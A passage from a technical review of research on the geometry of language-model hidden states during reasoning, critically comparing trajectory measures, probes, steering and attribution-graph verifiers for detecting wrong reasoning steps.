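directness = net displacement / path length

Directness is 1 for a straight line and 0 for a path that returns to its starting point. Two more measures describe a single bend:

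turning angle: θₜ = arccos[(vₜ·vₜ₊₁)/(‖vₜ‖‖vₜ₊₁‖)]

Menger curvature: κₜ = 2 sin θₜ / ‖hₜ₊₂ − hₜ‖

Menger curvature is 1 divided by the radius of the circle through three consecutive points, so a tight bend has a high value. The pencil trace gives these results:

| Move | Displacement | Length | Angle to the next move | Menger curvature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 to 2 | (1,1,0) | 1.41 | 90° | 1.15 |
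| Step 2 to 3 | (0,0,1) | 1 | 90° | 0.89 |
| Step 3 to 4 | (2,0,0) | 2 | – | – |

The path length is 4.41 and the net displacement, from (1,0,0) to (4,1,1), is 3.32, so the directness is 0.75. The longest move leads to the wrong step, but the geometry doesn't show that the step is wrong, since a correct calculation could have moved the state just as far.

Both bends are right angles, but their Menger curvatures differ because the measure also depends on distance. Menger curvature also cannot distinguish a path that doubles back along the same line from one that goes straight on. It is 0 for both, even though the turning angle is 180° when the path doubles back.

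"Curvature" has several meanings in this literature. *Representational Curvature Modulates Behavioral Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2026) defines it as the turning angle averaged over a few recent tokens. *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (2026) uses both the angle and Menger curvature. Liang and colleagues use the cosine of the angle, as do Damirchi, Meza De la Jara and colleagues in *Truth as a Trajectory* (2026). The cosine is 1 for a straight path and −1 for a reversal, so with this measure a higher "curvature" means a straighter path. Damirchi and colleagues describe higher values as more abrupt changes of direction, which is the opposite of what their formula gives.

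### What paths without reasoning look like

Some striking geometric results are close to what simple random processes would produce. The table gives approximate values for three artificial paths in a high-dimensional space.

| Path | Directness after 4 moves | Directness after 100 moves | Average cosine between successive moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Random walk (each move in a new random direction) | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 |
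| Unrelated points scattered around a centre | 0.25 | 0.01 | −0.5 |

The cosine of −0.5 arises because successive moves share a point. If that point happens to lie far to one side, the path goes out to it and back.

Anderson (2026), in *The Geometry of Thought*, measured this cosine across tokens in more than 25,000 reasoning traces from Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. It was about −0.4 in law, science, code and mathematics. Anderson interprets this as a sign that attention and MLP blocks drive reasoning in opposing directions. But −0.4 is not far from the value for unrelated points, so the zigzag may only reflect how much final-layer states differ from one word to the next.

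### Correct and incorrect solutions diverge late

Sun and colleagues studied three versions of Llama 3.1 8B: the base model, the instruction-tuned model and one distilled from DeepSeek-R1. For each numbered step, they trained a linear probe to distinguish the state just before that step's marker from the states just before the other markers. The probe for step 1 was more than 99% accurate at every layer. The probe for step 5 was 58% to 77% accurate before the first layer, depending on the model, and exceeded 90% only after layer 6. Sun and colleagues conclude that each step occupies its own region of the representation space and that these regions become more distinct in later layers.

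The result for step 1 is unsurprising because the state before its marker normally comes from the end of the prompt, which has the same wording for every problem. The results for later steps are more informative, but the model has to keep count to write the correct number after each "Step", regardless of how the reasoning is going.

Sun and colleagues applied the same probes to solutions written without a required format, to rule out an effect of formatting. The best layers were 83% to 93% accurate, compared with 59% for probes trained on shuffled labels. A better comparison would be a probe that always predicts "no", which would be about 80% accurate if a solution has about five markers and the researchers did not balance the test set. A baseline that used only text position would also help.

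Sun and colleagues then compared how far the final-layer state moved in correct and incorrect solutions from the instruction-tuned model.

| Move | Distance, correct | Distance, incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 to step 2 | 170.1 | 169.8 |
| Second-last step to last step | 79.9 | 75.7 |
| Last step to answer marker | 115.0 | 101.6 |

Correct and incorrect solutions covered almost identical distances at the start, but by the final move the incorrect ones covered 12% less distance. Classifiers also predicted the correctness of the final answer better from later steps. Those using the displacement between the first two states had an average AUROC of 0.63 across layers. Those using the state before the answer marker and the displacement leading up to it averaged 0.83, with 0.87 at the best layer.

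This prediction comes before the answer marker. However, the last step of a school mathematics problem usually states the result already, as in "so 18 remain", and the late signal may simply reflect that result.

### How much the path adds to a probe

The state before the answer marker had an average AUROC of 0.81 by itself, so adding the last displacement raised the average by only 0.02. The classifier was also linear, which limits what it could learn from the path. For any weights w,

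w·(h₄ − h₃) = w·h₄ − w·h₃

The earlier probe with weights (1,−1,−1) assigns a score of 2 to the last displacement of the pencil trace, (2,0,0), which equals its score for step 4 minus its score for step 3. A linear classifier trained on displacements is therefore a linear probe that takes two states as input instead of one. It cannot calculate the length of a displacement or the angle between successive displacements, because neither is a weighted sum of the numbers in the states.

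Sun and colleagues' results over three random seeds do not support their argument that correctness is reflected in how the model reaches its final state as well as in the state itself. At the best layer, the classifier with the last displacement had an average AUROC of 0.853, while the final state alone, compressed in the same way, reached 0.859.

The signal reflects more than solution length. The number of steps gave an AUROC of only 0.649, and the late-step classifier still reached 0.847 with correct and incorrect solutions balanced by length. But the classifier transferred poorly, with its AUROC falling from 0.87 to 0.73 on MATH-500, 0.64 on the general-knowledge questions of MMLU and 0.60 on GSM8K without the required format. The last test used the same benchmark as the original, so the classifier apparently depends heavily on how the model lays out its solution.

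In *Geometric Signatures of Reasoning*, Masoomi, Bazzaz and colleagues (2026) found a much earlier signal in paths across tokens. They used 86 MATH-500 problems and three Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. On held-out questions, they predicted from the first 20% of the tokens whether the answer would be correct, with an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.88.

Their seven features include the first, last and average states, so the classifier can again use much more than the shape of the path. It could succeed by recognising hard problems, which models more often get wrong. The length of the trace may also leak into the features. One feature, the mean velocity, divides the net displacement by the number of moves in the first 20% of the trace, and that number depends on the length of the whole trace. The early signal therefore doesn't contradict Sun and colleagues' finding that correct and incorrect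 paths start out alike.

### Steering towards an ideal path

Sun and colleagues also used the path to correct the model while it was reasoning. They first compressed the final-layer states to the 128 directions along which they varied most. For each step number, they averaged the compressed states of correct solutions to get a point μⱼ, and these points together form an ideal path. During a new solution, they measured the distance from the current state zⱼ to the ideal path:

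δⱼ = ‖zⱼ − μⱼ‖

If this distance or its running total exceeded a threshold, they moved the state towards μⱼ along the 32 most important directions. In the pencil trace, if the ideal fourth point were (3,1,2), the state (4,1,1) would be 1.41 away, and moving it halfway there would give (3.5,1,1.5).

Steering raised accuracy from 75.4% to 83.0% on problems that originally took six steps, and from 67.7% to 75.4% on seven-step problems. These gains could be as few as 13 more correct answers out of 171 and 5 more out of 65. Steering made almost no difference on problems with five steps or fewer, which were the majority. At least 97% of the answers that were already correct stayed correct.

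The result is evidence that moving the state can help on longer problems, but not that the ideal path represents good reasoning. Sun and colleagues do not report steering towards the average of all solutions or towards random points at the same distance. If either worked just as well, the benefit might come from keeping the state within its usual range.

They had more limited success using the late-step classifier to decide when to intervene. Adding the sentence "Wait, let me double check" before every answer lowered accuracy by 30.5 percentage points. When they added it only to the 12.3% of solutions that the classifier flagged, accuracy fell by 0.7 points. Flagging the same share at random would have lowered accuracy by about 3.8 points if the average effect had stayed the same, so the classifier chose better places to intervene than chance. Prompting the model to write another step worked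 better, correcting 26 of the 90 flagged solutions that were wrong and making 14 right ones wrong, a net gain of 0.9 points.

### Longer traces are less direct

Length is a more serious problem for paths across tokens, where one trace can have ten times as many points as another. In a random walk, making 100 times as many moves makes the path a tenth as direct. A wrong solution that runs longer can therefore look less organised even if the model moves in the same way throughout.

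*Tracing the Traces* (2025) reports that net displacement was generally larger for correct traces, while total movement was often larger for incorrect ones. Correct paths therefore look more direct, but a difference in trace length could produce much of this effect. *Beyond Scalars* (2026) found that net displacement grew with the number of tokens T, roughly as T^0.82 in correct reasoning and as T^0.53 in incorrect reasoning, which is close to the T^0.5 of a random walk. If path length grows in proportion to T, longer traces will be less direct even when they are correct, with a tenfold increase in T making correct traces about a third less direct and incorrect ones about two-thirds less direct.

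Gjølbye and colleagues tested what remains after a correction for length. They used 500 problems each from competitive programming, mathematics and Boolean satisfiability, which asks whether any assignment of true and false values can satisfy a set of logical conditions. They compared six reasoning models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with instruction-tuned models from the same families. To estimate each problem's difficulty, they used the success rates of 32 models. For each model and layer, they then fitted

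D = β₀ + β₁ log N + ε

where D is a problem's average directness, N is the average number of tokens in the reasoning and ε is the part of D that length doesn't explain. If the fitted line predicts a directness of 0.10 for a 5,000-token trace and the actual value is 0.12, ε is 0.02. Finally, they calculated the rank correlation between ε and difficulty.

Before the correction, the reasoning models took less direct paths on harder programming problems, with a median correlation of −0.73 between difficulty and directness. The correction reversed the sign, and the table gives the corrected medians.

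| Problems | Reasoning models | Instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | +0.41 | −0.04 |
| Mathematics | +0.05 | −0.11 |
| Satisfiability | +0.26 | +0.24 |

In programming, reasoning models thus took more direct paths on harder problems than the length of their traces would predict, while instruction-tuned models did not. In satisfiability, both groups took more direct paths than predicted, to a similar extent. In mathematics, the correlation largely disappeared after correction rather than reversing.

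The contrast in programming already appeared in the first 10% of the reasoning, and it held under three other methods of correcting for length. But the exact directness values depend on the method. Values from the main correction had a rank correlation of 0.96 with values from one alternative, but −0.003 and −0.62 with values from the other two. The variability of Menger curvature was more consistent across methods. In programming, its corrected median correlation with difficulty was −0.52 for reasoning models and about zero for the others, so the reasoning models' paths had more uniform bends on harder problems.

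These correlations concern difficulty, not correctness, and Gjølbye and colleagues do not treat them as a measure of reasoning quality. They also show that an uncorrected measure can mislead. Masoomi and colleagues, for example, distinguished easy from hard problems with an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.96 by counting the directions needed to capture most of a path's variance. For reasoning models on programming problems, Gjølbye and colleagues found that a similar count had a median correlation with difficulty of +0.65 before the correction and only +0.18 after it. Longer traces may therefore account for much of the apparent complexity of paths on hard problems.

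### Directness and the difficulty probe

The contrast in programming isn't explained by how well the models linearly represent difficulty before they start reasoning. Gjølbye and colleagues trained linear probes to predict difficulty from the last token of the prompt. In programming, the probes worked about equally well on reasoning models and their instruction-tuned counterparts, even though the corrected correlation between directness and difficulty was higher in every reasoning model. The models might still represent difficulty in a nonlinear way or use the same information differently.

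They also removed the directions that predict difficulty from the states of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. On programming problems, this reduced the share of variance in difficulty that a probe could explain from 21.5% to 1.2%, but the corrected correlation only changed from 0.4829 to 0.4828. This result is weaker evidence than it looks, because removing three directions from states with 3,584 dimensions could hardly change the distances between states.

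Steering the model along the difficulty direction had no more effect on the corrected correlation than steering it along random directions. This test is limited because adding the same vector to every state leaves the displacements between them unchanged, so steering can alter the path only indirectly, by changing what the model computes next.

### Does the path follow the logic?

*The Geometry of Reasoning* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether the movement between steps reflects the logical form of an argument. GPT-5 wrote 30 logical structures of 8 to 16 steps, then rewrote each one for 20 topics in English, Chinese, German and Japanese. The researchers ran these texts through language models and averaged the final-layer states over the tokens of each step. They compared pairs of texts that shared a logical structure, a topic or a language. The table gives the average similarities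 for Qwen3 0.6B, measured by cosine similarity for positions and displacements and by correlation for Menger curvature.

| What the texts share | Position | Displacement | Menger curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical structure | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.53 |
| Topic | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Language | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.13 |

Position depends mostly on language, while displacement and curvature depend more on logical structure. The pattern was similar in four other Qwen models and in LLaMA3 8B. Shuffling the steps reduced the similarities in displacement and curvature to 0.04 or less, but the similarities in position remained.

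Zhou and colleagues conclude that logic controls the direction and speed of the path. However, texts written from one template probably share more than their logic. A step that introduces an assumption may be short in every version, and one that draws a conclusion may always begin with a word like "therefore". Such patterns could also produce similar bends, and shuffling would destroy them too. Comparing several differently worded proofs with the same structure would help distinguish logic from sentence form.

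The models in this experiment read finished arguments and did not write their own, so Zhou and colleagues say they cannot relate their measures to the accuracy of a model's answers. Their method also requires text already divided into steps, as *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) points out.

### Change across layers and tokens

Damirchi and colleagues followed paths across layers to distinguish correct from incorrect answers to benchmark questions. They tried simple measures such as the length of each move, its acceleration and the total path length. Move length worked best on Llama 3.1 8B, but no measure consistently matched the accuracy of taking the model's most probable answer. The measures were even less consistent on Qwen2.5-14B.

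A measure like path length reduces each displacement to one number and discards its direction. Damirchi and colleagues therefore trained a small neural network on the full displacement vectors, and the network outperformed linear probes on several kinds of task. But it can learn much more than the shape of a path, because each vector contains everything a layer wrote into the residual stream.

Furuya and Tanimura kept to a single number but combined two kinds of path. Their score, StALT, measures how much the state changes from one token to the next and gives more weight to layers that change the current token's state the most:

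StALT = average over tokens t of Σ W_(t,ℓ) ‖h_(t,ℓ) − h_(t−1,ℓ)‖, summed over layers ℓ

W_(t,ℓ) = exp(c_(t,ℓ)) / Σ exp(c_(t,k)), summed over layers k

where c_(t,ℓ) = ‖h_(t,ℓ) − h_(t,ℓ−1)‖ is the change that layer ℓ makes at token t. Suppose a model has two layers, which change the current state by 10 and 15. Their weights are 0.007 and 0.993. If the states at these layers moved by 40 and 60 since the previous token, StALT is 59.9. The exponential function can thus give one layer almost all the weight.

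The table shows how well StALT ranked correct solutions above incorrect ones on MATH-500. It also gives the AUROC of two simpler scores, one that ranks shorter traces higher and one that uses the unweighted average change from token to token.

| Model | StALT | Shorter trace | Unweighted change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
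| SmolLM3-3B | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.40 |

StALT beat the preference for shorter traces on only one of the seven models, so counting tokens is usually about as good or better. But StALT captures more than length, because it still predicted correctness among Qwen3-4B traces of similar length. It also did better than the token count on the difficult science questions of GPQA-Diamond for all three Qwen3 models, though not for gpt-oss-20b.

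Furuya and Tanimura also changed how much reasoning Qwen3-4B had to do. StALT rose when they turned on the model's thinking mode. When they put part or all of a worked solution in the prompt, StALT fell for both correct and incorrect answers. It also fell when they trained the model on solutions to the test problems, although accuracy rose slightly. These results fit their view that StALT tracks internal reasoning. But each change also affected what the model wrote, so StALT may partly reflect the kind of text rather than the amount of reasoning.

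### Which measures need labels

The basic measures need only hidden states, but most of the claims about reasoning depend on some kind of label.

| Measure | Labels it requires |
|---|---|
| Path length, directness, turning angle, Menger curvature, StALT | None |
| Probes for step number | Step numbers, which the text can supply |
| Late-step classifier and ideal path | Whether each final answer is correct |
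| Neural network on displacements across layers | Examples labelled with the target property, such as correctness |
| Correlation between directness and difficulty | A difficulty score for each problem |
| Similarity between arguments | The logical structure, topic and language of each text |

Detecting errors in a new model with a label-free measure still requires some labelled answers, because a high score can indicate a correct solution in one model and an incorrect one in another. On MATH-500, more change from token to token tended to accompany correct solutions in Qwen3-1.7B (AUROC 0.72) and incorrect ones in Qwen2.5-Math-7B (AUROC 0.37). Chain-of-Embedding, an earlier label-free score based on change across layers, also reversed direction between these two models.

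## Tests that compare the signals on the same errors

In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026) come closest to a fair comparison of the signals. They tested linear probes, trajectory measures and attribution graphs on the same reasoning steps from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Their graph-based method, Circuit-based Reasoning Verification (CRV), was the best at detecting wrong steps, while the probes did little better than guessing. Probes have done much better in other studies, so it matters whether the graphs or some other part of the design produced this result.

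### How the graph classifier works

CRV has four stages:

1. The researchers train a transcoder for each of the model's MLP blocks and substitute it for the block. Each transcoder has 131,072 features, and a TopK rule keeps 128 of them active per token. Unlike the cross-layer transcoders of Ameisen and colleagues, each one writes only to its own layer.
2. They build an attribution graph for each reasoning step by tracing back from the model's next-token predictions at the step's last token.
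3. They prune the graph to the nodes and edges behind about 80% of the influence on those predictions, then summarise it in a fixed list of numbers.
4. A gradient boosting classifier, which adds up the results of many small decision trees, uses these numbers to predict whether the step is wrong.

The list has three groups of numbers. Global statistics include the number of features in the graph, the probability of the most likely next token and the entropy, or spread, of the whole prediction. Node statistics describe how active and influential the features are and how many are active at each layer. Topological statistics describe the graph's shape, such as its density and the shortest path from a word in the prompt to the output. None of the statistics include what a feature means, so in the pencil trace, a graph that runs through a "subtraction" feature could have the same summary as one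 that runs through "addition". CRV therefore can't directly check whether the model used the right operation.

Zhao and colleagues used three sets of problems: Boolean expressions such as "(True and False) or True", arithmetic expressions with single-digit numbers, and school maths problems from GSM8K. A larger Llama model labelled each step as right or wrong. For the Boolean and arithmetic steps, a program also checked whether the simplified expression still had the right value, and the researchers kept only the steps on which the model and the program agreed. They discarded everything after the first wrong step, because it is unclear whether a sound calculation that starts from a wrong number counts as correct.

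### Graphs ahead, probes near chance

Two baselines use only the model's output: the probability of the most likely next token, and energy, which combines the raw scores of all possible next tokens. Chain-of-Embedding (in two versions, CoE-R and CoE-C) and CoT-Kinetics measure how hidden states change from layer to layer. The linear probe and a two-layer MLP probe use the average hidden state of the step's tokens at one layer. The table gives each method's AUROC for detecting wrong steps.

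| Method | Boolean | Arithmetic | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of top token | 0.588 | 0.619 | 0.549 |
| Energy | 0.511 | 0.765 | 0.626 |
| CoE-R | 0.532 | 0.585 | 0.524 |
| CoE-C | 0.510 | 0.694 | 0.536 |
| CoT-Kinetics | 0.536 | 0.608 | 0.565 |
| Linear probe | 0.529 | 0.542 | 0.559 |
| MLP probe | 0.536 | 0.544 | 0.560 |
| CRV | 0.759 | 0.925 | 0.702 |

CRV had the highest score on all three datasets, and its lead on arithmetic held for expressions with five, seven and ten operators. Energy, which requires no access to hidden states, came second on arithmetic and GSM8K.

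The trajectory measures had a disadvantage that has little to do with geometry. Chain-of-Embedding and CoT-Kinetics are fixed formulas designed for whole chains of thought, while CRV was trained on thousands of labelled steps. A fixed formula also can't adapt when its score changes direction between models, as Chain-of-Embedding's did on MATH-500. Sun, Dong and colleagues trained a classifier on the same Llama model, and it did much better on GSM8K, though it predicted whether the final answer was correct.

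### Precision when errors are rare

Only 0.2% of the Boolean steps, 1.2% of the arithmetic steps and 6.6% of the GSM8K steps were wrong. AUROC does not depend on these error rates, so a method with a high AUROC can still produce mostly false alarms. Precision, the share of flagged steps that are wrong, does depend on the error rates. The area under the precision–recall curve (AUPR) averages precision over all levels of recall, the share of wrong steps that a method flags. A method that guesses at random has an AUPR about equal to the share of wrong steps, so an AUPR of 0.1 is poor if 10% of steps are wrong and good if 1% are.

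| Method | AUPR, arithmetic | AUPR, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.012 | 0.066 |
| Energy | 0.056 | 0.091 |
| CoE-C | 0.030 | 0.108 |
| Linear probe | 0.015 | 0.080 |
| CRV | 0.289 | 0.143 |

Compared with guessing, CRV's AUPR is about 24 times as high on arithmetic but only about twice as high on GSM8K. On the Boolean problems, its AUPR is still below 0.01.

CRV raises many false alarms at high recall. To catch 95% of the wrong steps on GSM8K, it also has to flag 79.6% of the correct ones. In 1,000 steps, it would flag about 63 of the 66 wrong steps and about 744 correct ones, so fewer than 8% of the flagged steps would contain errors, compared with 6.6% if every step were flagged. On arithmetic, CRV would need to flag only 37.1% of the correct steps, but errors are so rare there that just 3% of the flagged steps would contain one.

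A plot of the graph statistics suggests why. Wrong steps fell within the area covered by correct steps, and part of that area contained only correct steps. CRV can therefore identify some correct steps with fair confidence, but most of the steps that resemble errors are also correct.

### Training on one task and testing on another

Zhao and colleagues also trained CRV on each dataset and tested it on the others. Each row of the table is a training set and each column a test set.

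| Trained on | Boolean | Arithmetic | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 0.759 | 0.696 | 0.444 |
| Arithmetic | 0.616 | 0.925 | 0.570 |
| GSM8K | 0.458 | 0.551 | 0.702 |
| All three | 0.652 | 0.905 | 0.706 |

The classifier trained on arithmetic fell to 0.570 on GSM8K, below the 0.626 that energy scored without training. Two other transfers scored below 0.5. Training on all three datasets restored most of the performance on arithmetic and GSM8K, so one classifier can learn several kinds of error if it has examples of each.

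Zhao and colleagues conclude that errors in different tasks leave different patterns in the graph, but the graphs of correct steps probably differ between tasks too. For example, a word problem may activate more features than a bare expression, so a decision tree that learned a cutoff for feature count on expressions could misjudge ordinary word problems. The transfer results therefore don't separate differences in the errors from other differences between the tasks.

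### Two corrected calculations

The researchers then used the graphs to correct individual mistakes. One problem was (7\*((5+9)+7)). The inner sum is 5 + 9 = 14, adding 7 gives 21, and the correct answer is 7 × 21 = 147. The model reached 14 but then wrote 7 × 14 = 98 and 98 + 7 = 105, as if the last 7 were outside the brackets.

CRV flagged the multiplication step. Its most informative statistics pointed to an unusually high activation in a late layer. The researchers traced this to feature 91814, which is associated with multiplication. They reran the model up to the mistake and set that feature to zero. The model then wrote 14 + 7 = 21 and went on to reach 147.

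The other problem was (-(5+(4\*9))), where the model correctly reached 41 but then subtracted it from −1 and got −42. This time Zhao and colleagues amplified a multiplication feature, and the model multiplied 41 by −1 to get the right answer, −41.

Both cases are evidence that a single feature can affect which operation the model performs. They are weaker evidence about the patterns that CRV learned, because the researchers chose the features by their meaning, which the classifier does not use. With only two examples, it is also unclear how often such a correction works or whether suppressing feature 91814 would disrupt multiplication when it is the right operation.

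### Does the test isolate the graph?

CRV differs from the probes in more ways than its use of a graph. Its classifier is non-linear, and its inputs include the output's probability and entropy. Its graphs also cover every layer, while the probes used one averaged hidden state from a single layer.

The non-linear classifier does not explain the gap in AUROC. Logistic regression on the same graph statistics reached 0.764 on the Boolean problems, 0.895 on arithmetic and 0.738 on GSM8K, scoring higher than gradient boosting on two of the three datasets. Its AUPR on arithmetic was much lower (0.115 compared with 0.289 for gradient boosting), which suggests that combinations of statistics help pick out the clearest errors.

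The output's probability and entropy don't explain the gap either. When the researchers removed all the global statistics, which include both, the AUROC on arithmetic fell only from 0.925 to 0.896. Removing the node statistics instead lowered it to 0.883, and removing the topological ones to 0.909. The graph's shape therefore added little beyond the other two groups, although the paper calls the signal a structural fingerprint.

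This leaves open how much the edges contribute. Influence scores require a graph, but other measures, such as the number of active features, require only a transcoder. Zhao and colleagues do not report a classifier trained on transcoder activations alone. If such a classifier did nearly as well, the useful signal would come from the features, and detecting errors would not require tracing the connections between them.

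Another of their tests casts some doubt on whether the graphs capture the faulty computation itself. They built graphs at the last token of the previous step, before the model had written any of the step being judged. Compared with graphs from the end of the step, the AUROC was lower on the Boolean problems (0.687) and on arithmetic (0.860), but the same on GSM8K (0.703). The earlier graph might contain a faulty plan, or it might just indicate that a difficult step is coming, and difficult steps go wrong more often.

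The probes' results are suspiciously low in their own right. The labelling instructions for GSM8K required the judge to mark introductory phrases such as "Let's solve this step by step" as correct. If one correct step in six is an introduction like this, a probe that only recognised introductions and guessed on everything else would have an AUROC of 1/6 + 5/6 × 0.5 = 0.58, higher than the actual probe's 0.559. An averaged hidden state should easily contain enough information to identify these introductions.

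The training procedure may have limited the probes' performance. For GSM8K and the Boolean problems, the best layer for the linear probe was layer 0, where the hidden states are just token embeddings, so their average can only reflect which tokens the step contains. Zhao and colleagues chose the layers on a small validation set, and 1,000 Boolean steps would contain only about two errors. They also did not tune the MLP probe's weight on the rarer class, although Zhang, Chen and colleagues had done so for their probes.

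### Why other probes do better

The strongest contrast comes from *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (Sun, Stolfo and Sachan, 2025). The researchers gave Gemma 2 2B sums of two three-digit numbers and took the hidden state at the equals sign, just before the model wrote its answer. Their error detectors predicted only whether the first digit of the answer would be correct. Most were more than 90% accurate on a dataset where guessing would be right half the time.

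One type of detector uses two probes, one to predict the digit that the model will write and one to predict the correct digit. It reports an error if they disagree. In the later layers, the digits from 0 to 9 lie roughly in a circle, so the researchers tried a probe that measures an angle:

θ = atan2(w₁·h, w₂·h), digit = 10θ/2π

For instance, an angle of 108° stands for the digit 3. On plain sums, this probe and a logistic regression with separate weights for each digit both worked about as well as a neural network. A regression that predicted the digit from one weighted sum performed poorly, probably because a straight line puts 0 and 9 at opposite ends while a circle makes them neighbours. A weak result from one linear probe can therefore mean that the probe has the wrong form for the information.

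Sun, Stolfo and Sachan also considered whether the probes were doing the addition themselves. At layer 5, the digits of both numbers were already decodable with 88% to 100% accuracy, but no probe could predict the correct sum well until much later layers. They conclude that the later states contain at least partial information about the correct result, even when the model writes a wrong one.

The detectors were 80% to 90% accurate on GSM8K problems that required only addition, with each step written in a form like <a+b=c>. Detectors trained only on plain sums reached about 85%. The contrast with CRV's 0.570 after a similar transfer is less surprising given that the equals sign has the same role in plain sums and in these GSM8K steps, and the detectors predict the same target in both.

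Balanced data also makes these detectors look more precise than they would be in practice. On 685 GSM8K steps, the best detector flagged 178 wrong steps and 22 correct ones, a precision of 89%. Assuming half of those 685 steps were wrong, the detector's precision would fall to about 36% if only 6.6% of steps were wrong, as in Zhao and colleagues' data.

Ni, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025) offer a closer comparison in *ReProbe*, because they looked for any kind of error and did not balance the test data. Their probe, also called ReProbe, is a transformer with fewer than 10 million parameters. It takes the hidden states of every token in a step from all layers and combines information between tokens before averaging across the step. They trained it on about 32,000 of Qwen3-8B's solutions to mathematics problems, using step labels from DeepSeek-R1.

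On GSM8K, where about 6% of steps were wrong, ReProbe had an AUPR of 0.650, and a linear probe applied to each token's hidden states had 0.614. In Zhao and colleagues' test, which had a similar error rate, the linear probe had an AUPR of 0.080 and CRV had 0.143. The two tests used different models and judges, and Zhao and colleagues removed all steps after the first error, so the gap between the tests' scores does not measure the difference between the methods. Even so, the 0.614 result makes it unlikely that hidden states in general carry almost no information about wrong steps on GSM8K.

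| | Zhao and colleagues | Sun, Stolfo and Sachan | Ni and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen3-8B |
| Target | Any error in the step | Wrong first digit of a sum | Any error in the step |
| Hidden states | Average over the step, one layer | Equals sign, one layer | Every token, all layers |
| Wrong steps on GSM8K | 6.6% | About half | About 6% |
| Linear probe on GSM8K | AUPR 0.080 | Not directly comparable | AUPR 0.614 |

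Token position probably explains some of the difference. When Ni and colleagues replaced one token's states at a time with an average, the final token had the largest effect on ReProbe's score in about 40% of steps. The most influential token was a full stop in about 27% of steps. Averaging the states first can dilute a signal at the end of a step, although Zhao and colleagues report that a last-token probe did slightly worse than their averaged one.

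Even a good probe may not judge steps better than a model that reads only the text. Ni and colleagues compared ReProbe with process reward models, which are language models trained to judge steps from the text alone. On Qwen3-8B's GSM8K solutions, the best reward model had an AUPR of 0.702, compared with 0.673 for the best version of ReProbe. The gap on GSM8K was much larger for the longer reasoning of Qwen3-32B, where the reward model scored 0.930 and ReProbe 0.535. ReProbe did better on planning and general-knowledge questions, subjects on which neither method had been trained. For Qwen3-8B, its best version averaged 0.667 on these questions, compared with 0.595 for the best reward model.

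### Adding the geometry of attention

In *Attention-Graph Curvature for the Verification of Mathematical Reasoning*, Kim, Lutzeyer and Guo (2026) compared four ways of checking steps on *ProcessBench*, whose human annotators marked the first wrong step in each solution. They used 1,994 solutions from seven models with up to 8 billion parameters and trained a separate verifier for each combination of model and problem set. They tested whether adding the curvature of the attention graph as an input improves each verifier.

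This graph is neither an attribution graph nor a path of hidden states. Its nodes are tokens, and an edge connects each token to an earlier one that it attends to. If the attention weight is a, the edge has a weight of w = −log a, so weak attention gives a large w. The curvature of an edge from one token to another is

F = 2 − √w (Σ 1/√w_in + Σ 1/√w_out)

where w_in runs over the edges into the first token and w_out over the edges out of the second. Suppose there is one edge of each kind, both with weight 1. If the edge between them also has weight 1, its curvature is 2 − 1(1 + 1) = 0. If its weight is 4, the curvature is 2 − 2(1 + 1) = −2. A low value can therefore indicate a weak connection between two strong ones, though it can also result from having many neighbouring edges. This is a different measure from Menger curvature.

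The score in the table is the harmonic mean of the share of correct solutions in which the verifier flags no step and the share of incorrect solutions in which the first step it flags is the first wrong one. In the pencil trace, the earlier probe with a threshold of 0.6 would first flag step 3, which is not the first wrong step, so it would get no credit even though the solution is wrong.

| Verifier | Original input | With simple attention statistics | With curvature |
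|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral statistics | 0.326 | 0.330 | 0.347 |
| Linear probe, last token | 0.183 | 0.185 | 0.191 |
| MLP probe, last token | 0.299 | 0.302 | 0.304 |
| ReProbe, all tokens | 0.293 | 0.310 | 0.347 |

The spectral statistics describe, among other things, how much hidden states differ between tokens that attend to each other. Curvature improved the average score of every verifier. The gain was largest for ReProbe, which improved in 18 of the 22 combinations of model and problem set, and was not statistically significant for the MLP probe. Simple summaries of the attention weights improved ReProbe less than a third as much as curvature did, so the curvature formula may capture information that the summaries leave out. But Kim and colleagues did not test that difference for significance, and many problems appear in more than one of the 22 combinations.

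An attribution graph holds attention fixed, so these features could complement CRV. Nobody has tested the two together yet.

In the first column, the linear probe scores 0.183 and the MLP probe scores 0.299, even though both use the same hidden state and the search for the MLP probe's settings includes a purely linear version. The linear probe used default settings, with up to 4,096 weights and often fewer than 100 solutions to learn from. It can fit such a small training set almost perfectly, and Kim and colleagues chose the threshold for flagging a step on those same solutions, so the threshold could be badly wrong for new ones. Much of the gap between the two probes may therefore come from how the researchers trained them and set their thresholds.

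ReProbe's score also can't be compared with the results of Ni and colleagues, because Kim and colleagues used only the last layer and trained ReProbe on far fewer solutions.

### SAE features or raw hidden states?

Zhao and colleagues did not include SAE features, but other studies have compared them with raw hidden states as inputs to a classifier. An SAE computes its features from the hidden state, so the features can't contain information that the state lacks. They could still help if they made a property easier to learn, especially from few or unreliable labels.

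In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared probes on sparse autoencoder (SAE) features with probes on raw states, using 113 classification tasks and Gemma-2-9B. For the SAE probes, they picked up to 128 features whose average activation differed most between the two classes and fitted a logistic regression to them. For the raw states, they used five kinds of classifier, including logistic regression and a small neural network.

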